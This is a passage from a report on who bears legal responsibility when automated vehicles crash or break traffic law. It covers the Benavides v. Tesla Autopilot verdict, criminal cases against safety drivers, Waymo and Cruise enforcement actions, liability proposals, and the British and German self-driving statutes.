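The plaintiffs alleged three design defects. First, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on McGee's road. Second, Tesla monitored drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, when it could have used a camera. Third, the emergency brakes were designed to respond to obstacles in the car's lane but not to a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road.

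The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had led drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Their lead lawyer told jurors that the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, as Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reported. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, though he had probably watched other videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

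Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash, that he had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. It also argued that manufacturers would stop offering safety features if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused one.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. One of their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Tesla could argue that nobody would have predicted McGee's behavior in the last few seconds, but the strikeouts were the weakest point in its defense because the car had been recording his inattention for three months. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout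 after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

### The verdict and the arithmetic

On August 1, 2025, the jury found both McGee and Tesla responsible. It blamed Tesla's technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported.

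The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that, before the division of fault, compensatory damages for the victims' losses were $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for serious misconduct and which Tesla alone must pay.

| Amount, in millions of dollars | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
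|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
| McGee's share (67 percent) | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |
| Tesla's share (33 percent) | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.00 |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | | **242.57** |

The two amounts for Tesla's share match the judgment as reported in the news report *Benavides v. Tesla*. Some early coverage, including an article in The Daily Beast, said Tesla owed $329 million, adding the full $129 million in compensatory damages to the punitive damages. That total includes McGee's $86.43 million share, which Tesla does not owe. The public record does not show how much of that share his settlement covered.

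Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the main dispute over money has little to do with Tesla's 33 percent share of fault. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before a jury may award punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation contends that Tesla's compliance with industry standards and its efforts to reduce misuse rule out that finding. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case.

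Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages a defendant actually owes. Tesla's compensatory share is $42.57 million, so the cap would be $127.71 million and its total would fall to $170.28 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the jury's punitive award would fall within it. Tesla's constitutional argument would limit punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory share, for a total of $85.14 million.

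Judge Bloom rejected all of Tesla's requests in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Electrek, 2026), then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

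### Other Autopilot lawsuits

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in 2023, one of them over a death, according to Fortune (2023). The driver in the fatal case had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first Autopilot case with bystander victims to reach trial. The victims had not chosen the car, accepted its warnings or had a chance to control it, so Tesla could blame the driver but not the people suing.

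Since that verdict, Tesla has avoided putting similar cases before a jury. In June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over the first known pedestrian death involving Full Self-Driving, its more capable Level 2 system. According to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, Johna Story, 71, had left her vehicle on an Arizona highway in November 2023 to help direct traffic around an earlier accident. Sun glare was impairing drivers' vision, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving struck and killed her. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the car's driver, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Settles First FSD Pedestrian Fatality Case* (2026).

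Neither side disclosed the terms, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. The crash also led NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's cameras can detect hazards in glare, dust or fog. The agency escalated that investigation in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. In September, Tesla settled another case, over a fatal Autopilot crash into a fire truck, Electrek reported.

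Settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they produce no public finding about what the system did wrong or how much the driver was to blame. *Benavides* therefore remains almost the only guide to how a jury would divide fault between driver and manufacturer.

### Criminal charges against the human

Criminal courts have no equivalent of comparative fault, so a jury cannot assign a driver 67 percent of the guilt for a homicide. Prosecutors can charge a company as well as a person, but in the two best-known American cases involving driving automation they charged only the human.

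In March 2018, Uber was testing an automated Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving.

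Vasquez had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from growing complacent. Uber had earlier stopped assigning a second employee to each test car. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

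In *People v. Riad*, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the owner of an ordinary consumer car, a Tesla Model S, but did not charge Tesla. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's car left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot engaged, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years of probation in 2023.

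This pattern has practical reasons. Prosecutors can more easily show that a person was looking at a phone than prove that a company had a criminal state of mind, and a driver at Level 2 has a clear legal duty to watch the road. But in Tempe this meant that only the lowest-ranking person involved faced charges, although federal investigators had found serious failures at the company.

### The "moral crumple zone"

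In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people can hold the human operator of an automated system responsible for an outcome that the operator had only limited control over. She named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside because, in her account, the operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

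Elish's main examples come from outside road traffic. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor while poorly designed instruments gave misleading readings. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice affected the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over and lost control of the plane. Investigators and journalists focused on the operators' mistakes in both cases. Elish argued that automation had helped create those mistakes by leaving people to supervise, with little practice for the moment they had to act.

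Her argument still holds some operators responsible, depending on how much control they really had. In a partially automated car, that control depends on how well people can supervise a system that usually works.

### How well people supervise partial automation

Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave volunteers cars to drive for about a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo with partial automation. By the end, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample is small, but the change over time matters because a short test drive would have missed it.

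Warnings help less than one might expect. In 2024 the same institute reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but many still looked away and did other things. McGee's habit of shifting into park to clear a strikeout was a more extreme example.

Drivers who watch the road may still fail to prevent a crash. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes, then placed a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many of them had expected the car to respond. A camera that tracks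 where drivers look would not have detected this problem.

An NHTSA investigation of Autopilot that closed in 2024 examined 109 crashes with enough detail to judge when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Many of these drivers could have avoided the crash if they had been watching. The figures don't measure how often drivers successfully intervene, because crash data don't include the crashes drivers prevent. The Congressional Research Service describes the overall safety evidence on Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles as mixed.

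The research suggests that drivers usually have enough time to correct a partially automated car, but that using one makes them less likely to do so. If the dental clinic told its office manager to monitor the AI receptionist's calls, the manager would have a similar job, listening to hours of correct bookings before hearing one wrongful late fee.

### Did McGee absorb Tesla's blame?

*Benavides* only partly fits Elish's account. McGee had far more control than the pilots of Flight 447. His foot was on the accelerator, he could see the intersection from far away, and he did not have to pick up the phone. The parties agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by paying attention. Assigning him most of the fault does not seem unfair on those facts.

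The jury also rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, which would have put all of the blame on him, as the criminal case did with Vasquez. Comparative fault let jurors blame McGee for his driving and still hold Tesla responsible for a design that made such driving easier. The Daily Beast recalled that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said of Autopilot's users in 2018 that "they just get too used to it".

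Elish's argument applies better to the three months before the crash. McGee knew about his own strikeouts, but only Tesla could change how long a strikeout lasted or where Autopilot would switch on. Tesla also had data from a whole fleet of cars, while McGee had experience of one. Judging them only on the last five seconds before the crash would leave out most of what Tesla controlled.

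## Who counts as the driver when no human is driving

American law treats different parties as the driver for different purposes. NHTSA has treated the automated driving system as the driver under some equipment standards. Under traffic law, the driver is the system, its owner or whoever switched it on, depending on the state. A state cannot correct software by fining it or threatening to take away its license, so regulators have relied on recalls and company permits.

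### NHTSA's letter to Google

In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how to certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Several federal standards mention a driver, which a regulation defines as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description.

Google suggested that NHTSA could either ignore the references to a driver or read them as references to the driving system. In its reply, NHTSA (2016) chose the second option. The agency reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

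NHTSA's acceptance that the system was the driver solved only some of Google's problems. The brake standard required a foot control, which the system could not use, and NHTSA held that an interpretation could not override the standard's plain words. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA had no test for whether a light was visible to software, so it could not check a manufacturer's claim to comply. NHTSA told Google that the agency would have to write new rules and that Google could ask for exemptions in the meantime. Ten years later, NHTSA proposed dropping the foot brake requirement for vehicles that no human will drive.

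The letter covered only design rules for the car Google had described. It helped a manufacturer decide which controls to install, but the states still determined who should get a speeding ticket or compensate an injured pedestrian.

### State laws that name an operator

Under a 2019 Florida statute, an engaged automated driving system is "deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle", whether or not anyone is inside. In 2017, Texas made "the owner of the automated driving system" the operator, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws.

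Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and injures a cyclist. Under the Texas wording, police could cite the company that owns the driving system. Under the Florida statute, the operator is the software, not the passenger. Software has no money and cannot appear in court, and the statute does not specify who should pay the fine. An officer would need some other rule to cite the company, such as one that penalizes a car's registered owner.

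Neither statute decides the cyclist's lawsuit. Texas treats the owner as the operator "solely" for traffic and motor vehicle law, so the cyclist would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Evidence that the taxi ran the light would help. Florida courts have long held car owners liable for the carelessness of people they let drive, a form of vicarious liability. The cyclist could argue that the taxi's owner is liable for the software in the same way, but a court would first have to decide whether software can be careless. In both states, the cyclist could also bring a product liability claim against the developer.

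The Texas wording is harder to apply to a car that a family buys. The family owns the car but may have only a license to use its software, so the "owner" of the driving system could be the family or the developer.

Michigan law goes further for certain fleets that manufacturers run themselves, requiring the manufacturer to "assume liability" for each incident in which the driving system is at fault. An injured person then knows whom to pursue, though someone still has to decide what counts as fault by the system.

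California adopted its definition of an autonomous vehicle's operator in 2012, before any company offered driverless rides. If nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a robotaxi, that might be the employee who put the car into service or the passenger who pressed the start button. The passenger has very little control over the taxi, so it would make little sense to fine them when it runs a red light.

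### Tickets and fines

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car pulled over and connected the officers to a company representative. They could not write a ticket for a moving violation because no human was at the wheel, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Robotaxi Pulled Over in San Bruno Exposes Ticketing Gap*. California's definition of an operator at the time gave them no way to cite the company.

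A city can issue a parking ticket without identifying a driver, because it can attach the ticket to the car and bill the owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, with fines totaling nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

The parking fines average about $120 a ticket, which might persuade a human driver to park more carefully. But Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Spread over that many trips, the fines cost Waymo about five cents a trip. The fines alone give Waymo little reason to learn from the violations, though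 it has told the city that it is doing so.

License penalties are also difficult to adapt, because the same software drives every car in a fleet. California can suspend the license of a human driver who collects four points for violations within a year. If the state counted points against Waymo's software, four violations anywhere in the fleet could stop every car. If it counted them against each car separately, few cars would reach four points, even if the same error recurred across the fleet. It would be more useful to measure violations per mile and check whether the company had corrected the error.

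### California's notices of noncompliance

California addressed the ticketing problem in AB 1777, enacted in 2024. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice must identify the alleged violation, the license plate, and the date, time and place.

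After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company must send it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video, sensor data and the system's braking and steering commands under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations that implement the law for commercial service. If a company fails to forward a notice on time, the DMV may restrict or revoke the company's permit, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

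The notice itself carries no fine. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. Its main effect is to inform the agency that controls the company's permit, so it works more like a defect report than a ticket, although the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the procedure as a way for police to "cite AV companies for moving violations."

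This procedure is a reasonable way to deal with software, because a single illegal U-turn may reveal an error that thousands of cars share, and the DMV can require data that an officer at the roadside could not interpret. However, it works only if an officer sees the violation and the department then acts. The public record does not show how many notices police have issued. When the DMV explained its later restrictions on Waymo to reporters, it cited particular incidents and did not mention notices.

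AB 1777 also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message closing an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Officials have no equivalent power over human drivers. In October 2026 California added a financial penalty for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

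### Stopped school buses

Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus whose stop arm was out. NHTSA opened a defect investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including some after the company updated its software.

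The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo did not agree. The district could issue citations but could not order the cars off the road. Texas law barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles, and the state did not yet require a permit that it could withdraw.

NHTSA had more power over the cars because it could treat the failure to stop as a safety defect. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, about 11 weeks after the Atlanta incident.

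If a human driver illegally passes a stopped school bus, the state punishes the driver and the manufacturer has nothing to repair. With Waymo, the violation of state traffic law was also evidence of a defect under federal law, so a recall could correct the software that was driving. The recall went beyond NHTSA's usual role, which leaves driver conduct to the states, but the agency was using the authority Congress had given it over products.

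Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses in Austin after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted its freeway service in May, before its June recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which were to avoid highways until they received a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

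Waymo later returned to freeways. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways on November 11, as reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order covered Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

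The California DMV used its power to restrict a permit immediately when it finds an "imminent hazard". Under its rules, a company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo emphasized that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It kept driving on California's surface streets but paused freeway trips elsewhere, so the ban had effects outside California, where the state has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and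 Austin.

The second federal response was a pair of recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by November 30 Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. California can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system.

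The June recall is a reason for caution about relying on repairs alone. Waymo had responded to similar failures and resumed service, but its cars entered a construction closure again within months. NHTSA had no driving test to give the cars before they returned to freeways.

### Cruise and Pony.ai

California had been slower to act against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, Cruise's cars stopped at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Instead, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

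On October 2 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it video of the dragging. Cruise never regained California's permission to drive without a human, and General Motors eventually closed the robotaxi service.

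Federal authorities also acted against Cruise, mostly over its reporting. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. Unlike Uber, Cruise faced criminal charges, but for its reporting rather than for how its car drove.

The table compares how quickly each government acted.

| Case | Government that acted | Power used | Time to action |
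|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise pedestrian crash, 2023 | California | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Federal | Defect investigation, then a recall by Waymo | About 11 weeks after the Atlanta incident |
| Waymo in construction zones, spring 2026 | Federal | Recall by Waymo, after it had restricted freeway service | About a month after incidents on May 18 |
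| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | California | Immediate restriction of permits | 6 days |

Four incidents of differing seriousness are too few to show that states are always faster. But the permit explains much of California's speed, because the state could stop the driving before the company explained the fault. A recall requires someone to identify a defect and usually a repair, but it reaches every affected car in the country.

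The new power to restrict a permit also made the Waymo ban narrower. Under the rules that applied to Cruise, the DMV could only have suspended Waymo's service or asked it to leave the freeways voluntarily.

The two governments can also judge the same failure differently. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California after a rounding error shut down its driving system. NHTSA accepted the company's software repair for the three affected vehicles. California took away Pony.ai's driverless permit and, when it let the company drive again in late 2022, required a safety driver.

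### Waymo's crash record

These incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are less safe than human drivers overall. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

Waymo compares its rate of crashes with a reported injury against an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. This local comparison is much better than comparing a city taxi with a national average that includes rural highways. Waymo derives the human rate from police crash records and adjusts it for unreported crashes. For its own rate, it counts crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

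The result still depends on the company's choice of comparison and its adjustments to the human data, but small errors in either could not explain a difference of 82 percent. Deaths are harder to compare because there are so few. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three fatal crashes over this distance, so one or two more or fewer could change the result substantially.

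According to the California State Assembly, companies had reported to NHTSA 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving automated vehicles since the agency began collecting the data in 2021. Of those injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. The totals cover several companies and do not account for miles driven, so they cannot confirm Waymo's figure.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. It doesn't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or one that drives through a work zone while the workers are out of the way. Waymo could have a much better crash record than human drivers and still need to correct both behaviors. An injured person also can't use a low crash rate to work out whom to sue.

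### Who should pay for the software's mistakes

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that the law should treat driving software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. Under their proposal, if a careful and competent human would have avoided the crash, a court would find the computer driver negligent and its manufacturer would pay damages.

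Their rule would spare victims much of the difficulty of a product liability claim. If a driverless taxi passed a stopped school bus and hit a child, the family could show that a careful driver would have stopped, instead of having to find the error in the code or propose a better design. Juries already know how to judge that. The manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing to millions of safe miles, just as a human driver with an otherwise perfect record is still liable for one careless crash.

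The main objection to a human standard is that software and people fail differently. A computer that watches in every direction may be able to avoid a crash that no human could, but a human standard would excuse it for failing to do so. It may also prevent many ordinary crashes while making strange mistakes that a person never would, and liability for every such mistake could discourage a technology that reduces injuries overall. Excusing avoidable crashes is less serious if victims can still sue over a defective design, as Widen and Koopman would allow, but they would again need experts to prove their case.

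In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose compensating victims without regard to fault. Manufacturers would finance a fund for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Victims would claim from the fund and would generally give up the right to sue the manufacturer. The child's family would need to prove only that the taxi's operation led to the injury, not that the taxi should have stopped.

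Abraham and Rabin reason that once people no longer drive, there will be little driver negligence to investigate, and manufacturers will be best placed to prevent crashes. Charging manufacturers for crash injuries gives them a reason to keep improving their software even after it outperforms human drivers.

Critics can fairly object that manufacturers would also pay for crashes their software could not have prevented. If a speeding human driver hit a stationary robotaxi, the robotaxi's manufacturer might have to help pay for the injuries. That could raise the price of automated vehicles and slow the replacement of more dangerous human drivers. The proposal would also start late, when highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles. The United States has about 290 million registered vehicles, so more than 70 million would have to be highly automated, compared with the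 4,488 Waymo has now.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld sees less need for a new system. He argues that courts can apply existing product liability law to the performance of the whole fleet, because every car with the same software drives in much the same way. If testing before sale showed that the vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and the manufacturer warned buyers about the remaining risk, the design would ordinarily not be defective. The manufacturer would still be liable if the system malfunctioned.

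Geistfeld's approach would reward a manufacturer for reducing crashes overall and make its costs easier to predict. But the child in the school bus example might lose a design claim because the fleet had performed well elsewhere, even though any careful driver would have stopped. The child also never received the warning or chose to accept the risk. Geistfeld would have federal regulators set the testing requirements, which do not yet exist.

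## How Britain and Germany name a responsible party for self-driving cars

British and German law both specify in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require each self-driving vehicle to have a company that is responsible for it and faces penalties when the vehicle breaks traffic law, but most of the act will not take effect until late 2027. Germany's 2021 law divides duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a human technical supervisor. Both countries also let an injured person claim from the vehicle's insurer without first proving that a company was careless.

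### The roles in Britain's 2024 act

In a joint report of January 2022, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales proposed a new set of legal roles for automated driving. They wrote that the driver "can no longer be the principal focus of accountability for road safety", according to Autocar's *Law commissions outline legal proposals for self-driving cars*. Parliament adopted the roles in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*:

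- **Authorised self-driving entity:** the company with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally.
- **User-in-charge:** a person who is in position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it, because an authorized feature is driving.
- **Licensed no-user-in-charge operator:** a company that oversees journeys with no such person, and detects and responds to problems on the way.

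In Britain, the responsible party may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. A similar rule for a dental clinic's AI receptionist would require one of the businesses behind it to accept responsibility before the receptionist took any calls.

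The transport secretary has to authorize the vehicle before anyone can use it under the act. To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it in case they need to intervene. Autopilot would fail because a human has to watch the road. The authorization also specifies places and conditions, so a car might be authorized for motorways but not for city streets.

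The British government will judge safety against a statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It will apply this standard before a vehicle goes into use, whereas Widen and Koopman would apply a similar one in court after a crash. The government consulted on ten draft principles until September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It cannot authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a final statement.

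### A speeding offense

If an authorized car drives itself at 40 mph through a 30 mph zone while its owner sits in the driver's seat reading, the owner will commit no offense once the act is fully in force. The Law Commissions proposed an immunity covering offenses from speeding and running red lights to dangerous driving, as the barrister Lucy McCormick explained in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022). The immunity covers only how the car drives, so the owner must still be sober, licensed and insured, and pay any tolls.

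The car has still committed a "traffic infraction", which the act defines as anything that would be an offense if a person were in control. The regulator does not have to prove anything about that imaginary person's state of mind, so Britain avoids a question that Florida's statute leaves open, whether software can be careless.

The transport secretary can order the entity to prevent similar infractions, order it to compensate other road users, or fine it. A single infraction is also legal grounds for suspending or withdrawing the vehicle's authorization. Regulations still have to set the maximum fine, which may depend on the company's turnover. A fine tied to turnover could affect a large company far more than San Francisco's parking tickets affect Waymo.

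Passengers in a driverless taxi are not responsible for the speeding. The entity is still responsible, unless the operator "wholly caused" the speeding by breaking a licensing rule.

The act reserves prison for people who mislead the regulator. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information carries up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A manager who consented to the deception also commits the basic offense. So does the employee the company named as responsible for the information, unless that employee took all reasonable precautions. Cruise paid a fine for its false crash report, but in Britain its managers could be tried for a similar one.

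These rules would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver in Tempe. Since her job was to monitor the car, British law would also have treated her as its driver.

### Handing control back

Some self-driving cars will need to return control to the person in the driver's seat, for example before roadworks. The car must give a warning that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive, and allow enough time to take over. It must keep driving safely during that time, signal when the time is up, and cope safely if nobody responds.

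The user-in-charge generally loses immunity when the time to take over runs out, but sections 47 and 48 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* make two exceptions. If the user fails to respond and the car then stops dangerously in a fast lane, the user is not to blame for the dangerous stop. If the user takes over while the car is speeding, the user commits no offense if they slow down as promptly as a careful driver would.

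The act does not set the length of the warning, which will depend on later requirements. Ten seconds might be enough for someone looking out of the window but not for someone absorbed in a film. A defendant must also prove that the car was driving itself at the time, and the best evidence will probably be data that the company holds. Regulations under the act can require companies to share data with authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but the act does not expressly mention sharing it with the defendant.

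### An injury, and the insurer that pays first

Suppose the speeding car also hits a cyclist. A British crash victim normally has to prove that a driver was negligent, which is difficult when nobody was driving. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the car's insurer is liable if the car caused the accident while driving itself. This rule has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that the rule aims to spare victims a long and expensive claim against the manufacturer.

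Lawyers disagree about how much the cyclist has to prove. James Goudkamp, a legal scholar, describes the insurer's liability as strict, while the law firm Hogan Lovells writes that a claimant must prove the vehicle was at fault. The difference would matter if the cyclist swerved in front of a car that was driving perfectly. The statute's test is whether the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, which leaves courts to decide what counts as a cause.

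If the cyclist was partly to blame, the court reduces the payment. For example, if the damages are £500,000 and the cyclist, who was riding without lights, bears 20 percent of the blame, the insurer pays £400,000. For this calculation, the act treats the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault, so the court can compare it with the cyclist's behavior.

The insurer can then try to recover the £400,000 from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. The 2018 act leaves this claim to existing common law and product liability, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) points out, so the insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness. An insurer has more money and expert help than an injured cyclist, and it may see the same fault in dozens of claims. But if it cannot prove its case, the insurer bears the cost and probably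 passes it on to car owners through their premiums, which weakens the manufacturer's incentive to improve the software.

The owner in the driver's seat can also claim for an injury, so the exact moment of handover matters more to the owner than to the cyclist. If the owner had just taken control and carelessly crashed, the cyclist could still claim under ordinary motor insurance, but the owner could not claim from anyone.

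An insurer may refuse to pay an owner whose crash resulted from prohibited software changes or from not installing an update the owner should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay a cyclist injured in the crash, though it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

### Germany's 2021 law

Germany allows Level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas without a driver. The federal vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area, except on federally run highways. This resembles the American division between design and operation, but in Germany both levels of government must give approval before the vehicle carries anyone.

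Germany's Road Traffic Act assigns duties to three parties. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, protect its electronics and radio links from attack, and report tampering. The keeper, who runs the vehicle for their own purposes and is often its owner, must maintain its systems and arrange for its supervision. A robotaxi's keeper would usually be the company running the service.

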